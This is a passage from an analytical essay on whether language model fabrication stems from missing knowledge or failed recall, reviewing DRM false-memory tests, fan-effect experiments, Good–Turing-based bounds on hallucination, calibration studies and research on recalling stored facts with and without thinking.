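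When the list is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to remember it as a person does, because every word stays there unchanged while the model computes its answer. At each step the model can compare the current token with all the earlier ones, and some of its components specialise in finding an earlier match and copying what came next. A student who could look back at the printed list would also do well on a DRM test.

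De Langis and colleagues found that six open models could repeat strings of 50 digits from the prompt correctly at least 99% of the time, whereas people typically manage about seven digits. When the models had to reverse 15 digits, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%. A DRM recognition test is more like the repetition task, because the models only have to look up whether a word is in the prompt, without rearranging anything.

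In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, a list in the prompt is like a verbatim trace that can always be retrieved. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would accept "sleep" if it had only the gist of the list.

Ray Barman and colleagues agree that the prompt gives the model an exact record, but they also say that the model uses explicit reasoning to override a tendency to confuse lures with listed words. Their evidence for the tendency is that the lures lie close to the listed words in the model's internal vectors. But they scored only the first "yes" or "no" in each response. The model could get that right just by matching the test word against the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that there was a false memory to override.

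They also report a rate of zero for what they call parametric memory (knowledge in the weights). But the list was in the prompt in that test too, so the result isn't evidence about the weights.

A model can fail to retrieve information from its prompt when the prompt contains a lot of similar material. In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to retrieve a fact from a prompt that also contained competing facts. It was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competitors and almost always wrong with 200 or more. Longer prompts are also harder to use, so similarity may not have caused the drop. The result may still help explain why GPT-4.1 made a few errors with eight lists at once when Qwen made none with one list, although the models and instructions also differed.

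### Judging by resemblance

The embedding database has no such record to check. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a program computes for a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

For each DRM list, Ray Barman and colleagues compared test words with the centre of the listed words' vectors. They counted a word as recognised if its similarity to that centre passed a threshold, set so that no unrelated word passed. The unlisted word "sleep" is close in meaning to every word on its list, so its vector tends to be near the centre, sometimes nearer than a listed word's.

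Across 24 lists, 58.3% means 14 lures passed. The graph memory used a different embedding model, linked items that were similar enough and followed those links to find related ones. Five lures passed its threshold. Keyword search accepted none because it matches words and ignores meaning. That also makes it much less useful, and it agreed with the meaning-based search on only 15.5% of queries.

The companion paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes how close 58.3% is to a human rate of about 55%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Roediger and McDermott's students *recalled* the lures about 55% of the time, while the database's task was closer to a recognition test, where the students' rates were 72% or higher.

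The rate also depends on the embedding model and the threshold. The companion paper gives the threshold as 0.82, while *The Price of Meaning* gives 0.864 for the same model, lists and rate, so it isn't clear which threshold produced the rate. The more robust finding is that lures passed far more often than unrelated words over a wide range of thresholds.

### When must a lure be accepted?

Ray Barman and colleagues also prove a theorem about lures. It covers systems that give each item a single score for how closely its vector aligns with a query vector, and accept the item if the score passes a threshold.

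Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and every word on the list passes it by at least 0.05, so that each scores 0.85 or more. Suppose also that the lure's vector is almost a mixture, or weighted average, of the listed words' vectors, with a leftover difference of length 0.02. The lure's score then follows in three steps:

1. The score of a mixture is the same mixture of the scores. An average of numbers that are all at least 0.85 is itself at least 0.85.
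2. If the query vector has length 1, a leftover of length 0.02 can change the score by at most 0.02.
3. The lure therefore scores at least 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. That is above 0.80, so the system accepts it.

In general, with a threshold $\tau$, a margin $m$ and a leftover no longer than $\delta$,

$$\text{score of lure} \geq \tau + m - \delta$$

and the system must accept the lure whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $m$. Nothing is missing from this system's memory. It has a vector for every word on the list and still makes the error, because the score measures resemblance to the list and the lure resembles the list.

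In the example, raising the threshold to 0.84 eliminates the error, because all the listed words still pass and a lure with a score of 0.83 does not. Ray Barman and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that no adjustment of the threshold can eliminate the error as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the margin, is therefore too strong. Their proof rules out every such adjustment only if $\delta$ is exactly zero. That can't happen with cosine similarity, which treats every vector as having length 1, because a mixture of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1.

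A second problem is with the data. The paper reports that all 24 lures satisfied the theorem's condition, but the database accepted only 14. It would have accepted all 24 if they had satisfied the condition at the threshold used in the experiment, so the other ten must have failed it at that threshold.

The theorem also doesn't predict how often lures will meet the condition, and it excludes any system that can check an exact record, as a language model can when the list is in the prompt. Whether it applies to facts in a model's weights is an open question, because a model has no single threshold that a fact must pass before it appears in an answer, and nobody has shown that recall from the weights works like a similarity score. The theorem is best seen as showing that one simple kind of memory can produce false memories without losing anything it stored.

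All five of the paper's authors list Sentra, a company that works on AI memory, as an affiliation, and one also lists MIT. They also declare financial interests in a second company, Dynamis Labs. They therefore have a commercial interest in their conclusion that larger models will not remove these errors and that AI memory needs new designs. This is a reason to look carefully at their broader claims, but not an objection to the proof, which anyone can check.

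### More facts about the same things

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues is more informative about prompts than the DRM test because the model failed often enough to show a pattern. It tested for the fan effect, which the psychologist John Anderson described in people in 1974. The more facts people have learned about something, the more slowly, and often less accurately, they recognise any one of them.

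The prompt lists facts such as "The lawyer is in the park." The fan of "lawyer" is the number of listed facts that mention the lawyer. The test includes these facts and recombinations such as "The lawyer is in the bank," whose person and place both appeared in the list but never together. With 32 facts in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% as the fan increased from one to two.

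In a larger version, the researchers used invented names for objects and locations so that the model could not draw on anything it had learned about them in training. They put 980 pairs in the prompt, with fans ranging from 1 to 20, and tested the model on these and 980 recombinations. They ran the test five times, with new names each time. The model answered "old" to 97.0% of real pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20. For recombinations, the rate rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

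The probabilities behind the answers show the same asymmetry. Cao and colleagues measured the logarithm of the model's odds of "old" over "new", which is zero when the two are equally likely. For real pairs the average rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, so the model favoured "old" slightly more strongly. For recombinations it rose from about −4.7, or odds of roughly 110 to 1 in favour of "new", to zero.

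This result helps to choose between two theories of the human effect. In Anderson's theory, a cue such as "lawyer" shares a limited amount of activation among the facts connected to it. More facts mean less activation for each, so real facts should become harder to recognise. In global-matching theories, a person judges familiarity by adding up how well the test item matches everything they studied. A recombination half-matches two studied facts at a fan of 1, one about the lawyer and one about the bank, and six at a fan of 3. Recombinations therefore become more familiar, but real facts don't become harder to recognise. GPT-4.1 showed this second pattern.

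Human results are mixed on whether correct acceptances fall as the fan increases. Cao and colleagues cite one experiment in which false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, but correct acceptances did not fall consistently. In another, as the fan went from 1 to 2, false acceptances rose from 3% to 7% and correct ones fell from 98% to 90%.

The model's figures need some care:

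- Correct acceptances rose slightly along with false ones, so part of the change may be a greater readiness to answer "old". A measure that allows for this was lower at a fan of 20 than at its peak, but it did not fall steadily in between.
- The model answered all the questions in one growing prompt. From the first group of 280 questions to the last, false acceptances rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. The order was random, so this can't by itself create the fan effect, but names with a high fan also appeared in more of the earlier questions, which may have made them more familiar.
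- According to the paper, each fan level had 20 objects and 20 locations. At a fan of 20, the studied pairs would then use up all 400 possible combinations and leave no new ones to test. The recombinations at that level must have been made in some other way, so the 52.5% is less secure than the rise at lower fans.

Even so, the experiment fits two predictions of the reconstruction explanation. Errors became more common as the number of related facts grew, and they occurred while the correct facts were still available. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since all 980 pairs were in the prompt and the model recognised nearly all of them. But the objects were invented, so nothing was typical of them and no schema was involved. The errors combined familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, which makes them closer to the DRM illusion than to people's false memories of books in an office that had none.

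### Do similar facts interfere in the weights?

A fact stored in a model's weights is more like human long-term memory than a fact in the prompt is. Ray Barman and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a public set of factual questions, without giving it any documents, so it had to answer from its weights. They then grouped the questions by how many Wikipedia sentences were similar to each one.

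| Similar sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50 to 200 | 25.7% |
| 200 to 500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

The paper presents this as interference between facts in the weights. Such interference would be strong evidence for reconstruction, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The main difficulty is that the analysis covers all the questions, and nobody checked whether the model had stored the answers. The fall from 100% to 11.3% could therefore reflect more missing facts, worse recall of the facts the model has, or both.

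The paper doesn't report controlling for popularity, a confound that could bias the result in either direction. If obscure subjects have more loosely similar sentences, the low accuracy in the crowded groups may just reflect rare facts. If famous subjects have more, popularity should have raised accuracy in those groups, and the true effect of crowding would be larger than it appears. The type of question might also be a confound, since a question about a capital city is probably easier than one about a film's producer, and the two may differ in how many sentences resemble them.

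The measure of crowding is also loose. The researchers counted a sentence as similar to the question if the cosine similarity was above 0.4. In their DRM test, which used the same embedding model, they needed a threshold of at least 0.82 to exclude unrelated words. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the DRM test compared words with the centre of a list, but many of the sentences counted as neighbours may have had little to do with the question. These sentences also came from a sample of Wikipedia rather than the language model's training text.

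Finally, the paper doesn't say how many questions were in each group. The first group may have been tiny, since a small model got a perfect score on it but only 25.7% on the next. Without the first group, accuracy falls from 25.7% to 11.3%, which is still a considerable drop but a much smaller one.

A better test would use only facts that pass a storage test like that of Calderon and colleagues, and would compare equally popular facts with different numbers of neighbours. It would also check whether the model's wrong answers often belong to one of the neighbours, as they should if similar facts interfere.

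### What a closed-book test would look like

To make the DRM test comparable with human memory, an experimenter would have to train the model on the lists and then ask about them with no list in the prompt. No published experiment seems to have done this. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) is probably the nearest, but it used sentences rather than word lists.

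Orhan took 19 models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights and trained them on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing each sentence one to three times. To test recognition, he paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the answer as correct if the model assigned the studied sentence a higher probability. Some of the new sentences were paraphrases, and others differed from the studied sentence by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Accuracy was very high after one exposure and nearly perfect after two or three.

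The weights can therefore hold something like a verbatim trace, at least for a while. A model that had kept only the meaning of a sentence would not be expected to favor "obligation" over "duty".

Recall was more fragile than recognition. After three exposures to a sentence, most models could complete it almost perfectly when given the first half. Orhan then continued to train one of them, GPT-J, on sentences from news articles. Its recall of the original sentences dropped sharply within about ten training updates and more slowly after that, although it could still recall some after 100,000 updates. Its recognition declined much less, so for many sentences the weights still carried information about the exact wording when the model could no longer produce it. This resembles a recall failure more than missing knowledge.

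Orhan's test differs from a DRM test in two ways. Each new sentence resembled one studied sentence, whereas a DRM lure works because it resembles a whole list. Orhan's test was also a choice between two sentences, so a model could pass even if both scored as highly familiar, as long as the studied one scored slightly higher. In a DRM test, "sleep" appears by itself, and the model has to accept or reject it.

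In a closed-book version, an experimenter might train a model on several hundred numbered lists, such as "List 14: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and later ask whether "sleep" was on List 14. The model would need practice on other lists with both "yes" and "no" as correct answers, so that it didn't just learn to agree. The experimenter would also need to ask about lures for lists the model never received, as Roediger and McDermott did, and check at intervals which lists the model could still reproduce in full. Training on new material can disturb what a model has already stored, so the experimenter would need to check unrelated facts as well.

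If forgetting alone caused the errors, the model would accept more wrong words as it forgot the lists, but it would accept "sleep" no more often than "chair". If it used the gist, it would increasingly favor "sleep" over "chair" as its exact recall declined, especially for lists with more related words. The strongest evidence against the knowledge-gap explanation would be a model that accepted "sleep" while it could still reproduce List 14 word for word.

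## How much fabrication follows from facts a model never learned?

The strongest argument that missing knowledge causes fabrication is statistical, and it starts with facts that were never in the training text. No model can recall such facts from its weights, however well it learns, but we can estimate how much is missing. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala derive from this estimate a minimum rate of fabrication for models that meet certain conditions.

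### Counting what is not there

Alan Turing devised the Good–Turing estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a researcher draws 20 birthday notices at random from a huge archive. One person appears in six of them, another in five, another in three and another in two. Four more people appear once each. The estimate divides the number of people seen exactly once by the number of notices, which gives 4/20, or 20%. About one in five further notices should therefore be about someone who isn't in the sample.

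To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 20 notices at random. The person in it will be missing from the other 19 only if it is one of the four single notices, which has a chance of 4/20. The next notice from the archive is just as random, so the chance that it concerns somebody new is about the same.

In symbols, if person $i$ features in a share $p_i$ of all notices, the expected number of people who appear exactly once among $n$ notices is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

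$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

which is exactly the share of the archive that a sample of $n-1$ notices would be expected to miss.

The estimate is a share of the notices rather than of the people, so it is 20% even though half of the eight people appear only once. The birthdays of those four people are in the sample, and counting them only helps estimate how many other people are absent.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

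A model could avoid fabrication by only repeating its training text, but it would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimises. The penalty for each new piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a model that assigned zero probability to notices about new people would incur an infinite penalty if one appeared.

If 20% of notices concern new people, the best predictor assigns about 20% of its probability to them. It has no information about the date for each new person, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are excellent predictions, but the model also generates its output from them, and a date picked this way is wrong 364 times out of 365.

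The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to models that generate text. If a model is calibrated, all the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the language it learned from.

This is a weak requirement, since even a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets it. It applies to whole statements, not single words. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

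Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Suppose that the responses to which a model gives a high probability make up 90% of its output but only 80% of real text. Multiply the probabilities of all these responses by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At $s = 1$, the average penalty changes at the rate

$$\text{share of output} - \text{share of real text} = 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$$

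This is positive, so making $s$ slightly smaller would reduce the penalty. If training has reached a point where no such small adjustment helps, the two shares must be equal. The gap between them, $\delta$, is the paper's measure of miscalibration.

### The minimum rate and its conditions

Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions:

- Each training document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed source.
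- The training text contains no errors.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They call this regularity.

The second assumption favours the model, since errors in the training text would probably increase fabrication. The regularity assumption is much more restrictive because it limits the result to arbitrary facts, such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday, and excludes facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

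With at least 99% probability, any model trained on $n$ documents then satisfies

$$\text{fabrication rate} \geq \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The third term on the right allows for the few unseen statements that are true, and the last allows for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose that, of a million posts about people's lunches, half state a fact that appears in no other post. The last term is then 0.007, and the third is negligible because so many false statements about lunch are possible. A calibrated model must therefore fabricate at least 49% of the statements it generates about lunch.

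No higher minimum fabrication rate can hold in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training text. If the share of facts seen once is 20%, the algorithm repeats a memorised fact 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is close to calibrated and fabricates at most 20% of the time. Since it forgets nothing, all its fabrication comes from facts that were never in the text.

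However, this bound is useless for birthdays at 99% confidence. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 82%, far more than 20%.

### Birthdays

The newer theorem by Kalai and colleagues closes this gap, and it also allows for prompts and abstentions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the $N$ training examples, ignoring any "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

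$$\text{error rate} \geq \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum depends on the amount of data:

| Birthday statements in the training data | Minimum error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
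| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The minimum rises with $N$ only because the singleton rate is held at 20% while the correction for sampling error shrinks. The paper also proves that some calibrated algorithm does almost as well as the theorem allows. With 100 million statements, that algorithm's error rate would be at most 20.1%.

The proof treats the model as a classifier and tests it on a set of statements, half of them true statements from the training source and half random falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a birthday if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice the share of test items it classifies wrongly. In the example, 20% of the true statements concern people who are absent from the training text. The model gives each of their possible birthdays a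 probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects the true ones. These make up 10% of the whole test, so the model's error rate when generating birthdays is at least about 20%.

The error rate weights each question by how often it comes up. Einstein's birthday comes up often, so an error rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is wrong about one person in five.

The 20% is hypothetical. The real singleton rate is hard to measure because companies rarely release the training data of commercial models. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can distort the count. If the researcher in the first example kept one notice per person, all eight people would be singletons and the estimate would rise from 20% to 100%.

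### Are real models calibrated?

Base models, which have had only pretraining, seem to be fairly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On questions where 70% of a calibrated model's answers agree, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models were close to calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

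This makes the premise plausible for base models, although it isn't quite the quantity in the theorems, which compare the model's output with the text it learned from.

Most people use models that have had further training, which often damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained on preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% but increased calibration error by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes it partly to benchmarks that reward guessing.

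The theorems therefore guarantee little about a finished chatbot, but that doesn't mean it fabricates less. Suppose two chatbots are asked for birthdays that were not in their training text. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, while one that always answers "1 January" with complete confidence is wrong 364 times out of 365. Both are miscalibrated. Giving up calibration lets a model avoid fabrication only if it also abstains.

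### Changing the number of singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

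A calibrated model should have ended up near 100%. The lower figure shows how loose the bound can be, but it doesn't contradict the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found less fabrication when fewer facts appeared only once. Missing facts may not be the only reason. When more facts appear only once, the model also trains less on the facts that do appear, so some of the extra errors may concern facts it learned poorly.

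In another experiment, they kept the facts the same but deliberately miscalibrated the model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-Small, the smallest model, fabrication fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased fabrication, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

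The T5 result still matters because repeating examples made the model fabricate less without adding any facts. Miao and Kearns think it was producing more of the facts it had learned with high confidence and fewer statements it was uncertain about.

### Fabrication without calibration

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) centres its theory on a model's innovation rate, the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. If the training data contain no errors, every false statement is new, so the fabrication rate can't exceed the innovation rate. The paper proves that the fabrication rate usually can't be much lower either, whether or not the model is calibrated.

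Suppose there are at most $K$ true statements, and $U$ statements that are absent from the training data and equally likely to be true. Then, for a chance of failure $\varepsilon$ larger than $K/U$, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

$$\text{fabrication rate} \geq \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon U}\right)$$

With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bracket is 0.98. A model that innovates 30% of the time would, with 95% probability, fabricate between 29.4% and 30% of the time.

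A second theorem gives a much lower minimum for fabrication but holds with greater certainty. If a model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false because most unseen statements are false. If it puts a lot of probability on one new statement, that one is almost certainly false too, because the data gives no way to tell which new statements are true.

Neither minimum shrinks as the training data grows. More data can still help by making the model innovate less, but it doesn't make the remaining innovations more likely to be true.

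Much of this follows from regularity. If nearly all new statements are false and the model can't tell which are true, any new statements it produces will nearly always be false. The more useful lesson is that missing knowledge isn't sufficient for fabrication, because a model that never produces new statements fabricates nothing, however many facts it lacks.

The experiments add little. Das and Srivastava trained models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words, then asked a person and four language models whether each output could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that the judges rejected, but the judges assessed whether an output could be a review, not whether it was true. The paper leaves open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

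### When a guess can be right

Regularity fails wherever the training data contain clues about unseen facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever discover anything, because practically every new statement would be false. They add a set of promising candidate statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If the candidates a model produces are true with average probability $\gamma$, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every fabrication among them. That is one discovery per fabrication when $\gamma = 0.5$, and one for every four fabrications when $\gamma = 0.2$.

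They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose a material's formula from its elements, its properties and a description of its structure. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. When they tested the model on other materials from the same database, a higher share led to more correct new formulas and more wrong ones. The same conditions can therefore produce both discoveries and fabrications, although this share isn't exactly the quantity in the theorem, because a combination of elements can cover several materials.

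Many ordinary facts are also partly predictable. A model that never received Freddie Frith's birthplace could still do better than chance by choosing an English town. If missing facts make up 20% of the questions and a typical answer is right for 30% of those, guessing typical answers produces errors on 14% of all questions, instead of the nearly 20% that random guessing would produce. General knowledge reduces fabrication, but the errors that remain are typical answers. The theorems set a minimum for the number of errors and don't predict which false answer appears.

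### Errors that missing facts do not require

Some false answers don't result from a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model suits the task.

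Kalai and Vempala argue that invented references are not a case of missing knowledge, although they look like one. Academics want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university's website and in several indexes. Apart from very recent work, few titles should appear only once in the training data, so the Good–Turing estimate of how many are absent should be low. Three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but on this argument such errors are not statistically inevitable.

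Fabricated titles must therefore have another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model's weights have to hold a great deal besides titles. If so, the fabrications would still come from a knowledge gap, but the gap would exist because the model failed to store titles that were in its training text. They note that looking titles up in a database could help even if the database were built only from that text. The database would help just as much if the model had stored a title but failed to recall it, so its success wouldn't show whether storage or recall had failed.

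## How often does a model get wrong a fact it has stored?

Researchers can tell a missing fact from a recall failure by asking the model for the same fact in several ways. Errors on stored facts make up less than a tenth of all errors by one measure and more than half by another. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing a fact.

### Two tests for the same fact

In the largest study, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts. They took the facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in pretraining text, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each.

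One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. The storage test gives the model the band's Wikipedia article up to Paterson's name. The model can pass either by continuing the text or by answering a question.

The test for knowing the fact is much stricter. The model must answer four questions without seeing the article, and most of its answers to each question must be right. For two direct questions, the answer is the name that comes later in the article (who was the bassist?). One uses the article's own words and the other uses everyday language. For two reverse questions, the answer is the name that comes earlier (which band did Bobby Paterson form with three people from Friends Again?).

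Calderon and colleagues ran this second test both with and without thinking, which is text that a model generates before its answer. The results sort the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Stored, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
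| Stored, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Not stored, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither stored nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 24% to 34% of all the facts despite having stored them, and with thinking, they still failed to recall 11% or 12%. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of these models' failures on this test. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 87% of the facts it failed to recall even with thinking.

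The four-question rule makes recall look worse than most users would find it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. It therefore failed in both directions for only about 8% of its stored facts. In the other failures, it could produce the fact in one direction but not the other.

The storage test may count some facts as stored when the model only inferred them from the passage. The typical passage is about 100 words long, and a well-informed reader could work out some of the missing names without having learned them. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit such inference by excluding guessable facts and keeping thinking off during the test. The passages don't give the answers away, since the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed for only 14% of the facts, but a larger model has more general knowledge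 to guess from. Running the same test on facts from after a model's training ended could show how much this matters.

Wikipedia's subjects are also relatively prominent, so a storage rate of 95% for its facts is little evidence that models store the birthdays and lunches of obscure people, the kind of fact on which the statistical minimum on fabrication is based.

Calderon and colleagues' results for Google's Gemma 3 models suggest that larger models store more facts and also recall a larger share of what they store, although the researchers conclude that size doesn't necessarily improve recall. From the smallest Gemma to the largest, the share of facts stored rose from 14% to 76%, and the share of stored facts that the model recalled without thinking rose from 6% to 47%. Recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32% of all facts, but the largest model had far more stored facts that it could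 fail to recall.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages (popular facts) with facts from the least-viewed fifth (rare facts) to see which stored facts are hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored. About six in seven of its failures on rare facts involved facts it had stored. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in the training text, but the difference in recall is large.

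Models show a similar pattern on reversed questions. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. On multiple-choice versions, the disadvantage mostly disappeared, and nine models did better on the reverse questions.

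Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions but cannot use it to generate an answer in reverse. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because a model with only a one-way link could choose the right answer. If one of the options is "Love and Money", the prompt contains the band's name, and the model can go from the band to its bassist in the order it learned them. The result does support the more modest claim that the fact is somewhere in the weights.

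Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons between questions in the article's words and questions in everyday language, and found no significant difference. But they compared overall scores, so rewording could still have turned some right answers into wrong ones if it turned about as many wrong answers into right ones.

### What thinking adds

Thinking helps with these questions, which is surprising because they involve no calculation or chain of steps. In the profiles of the seven models whose developers had trained them to think, it recovered between 42% and 64% of the facts that the models had stored but did not know directly, and only between 4% and 19% of the facts they had not stored. The second range is based on few facts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had failed to store only about 40.

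Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap in recall between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps the model recall facts, much as a person with a name on the tip of their tongue finds it by thinking of related things. If thinking helped by making answers more varied, so that a right one turned up more often by chance, the answers should also have become less consistent. Instead, the models trained to think became more consistently right. The Gemma models, which had no such training, were right at least once for more questions but reliably right for fewer when told to think step by step. The model might also infer the answer from other facts. This is harder to rule out, although inference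 would not obviously favour stored facts so heavily.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps. They used three models that can run with or without thinking and drew up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking made a right answer more likely to appear among the samples, however many they drew. For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, it nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer in some cases. Complex questions did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from breaking questions into steps.

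Thinking helps partly because of its length, regardless of its content. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching to thinking mode. On one set of questions, performance fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

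The model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its ordinary thinking, so meaningless filler produced most of the gain on a single try. The gap between filler and real thinking widened when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of many sampled answers was right.

The remaining benefit came from related facts the model produced before answering. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that gave the answer away and supplied the other facts in the prompt, with thinking off. The model still answered correctly, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead.

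Across both sets of questions, facts of this kind helped much more than filler of the same length. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to spreading activation in human memory. The Nepal example also resembles the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, because a list of nine kings is the kind of text that would come before the name of the tenth.

The related facts come from the same weights as the answer and can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with search to check them. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

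Models may not yet make full use of reasoning to recall facts they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction such models don't need for mathematics or programming. The paper also shows that further training with rewards for right answers can teach a model to recall more of what it has stored.

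### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

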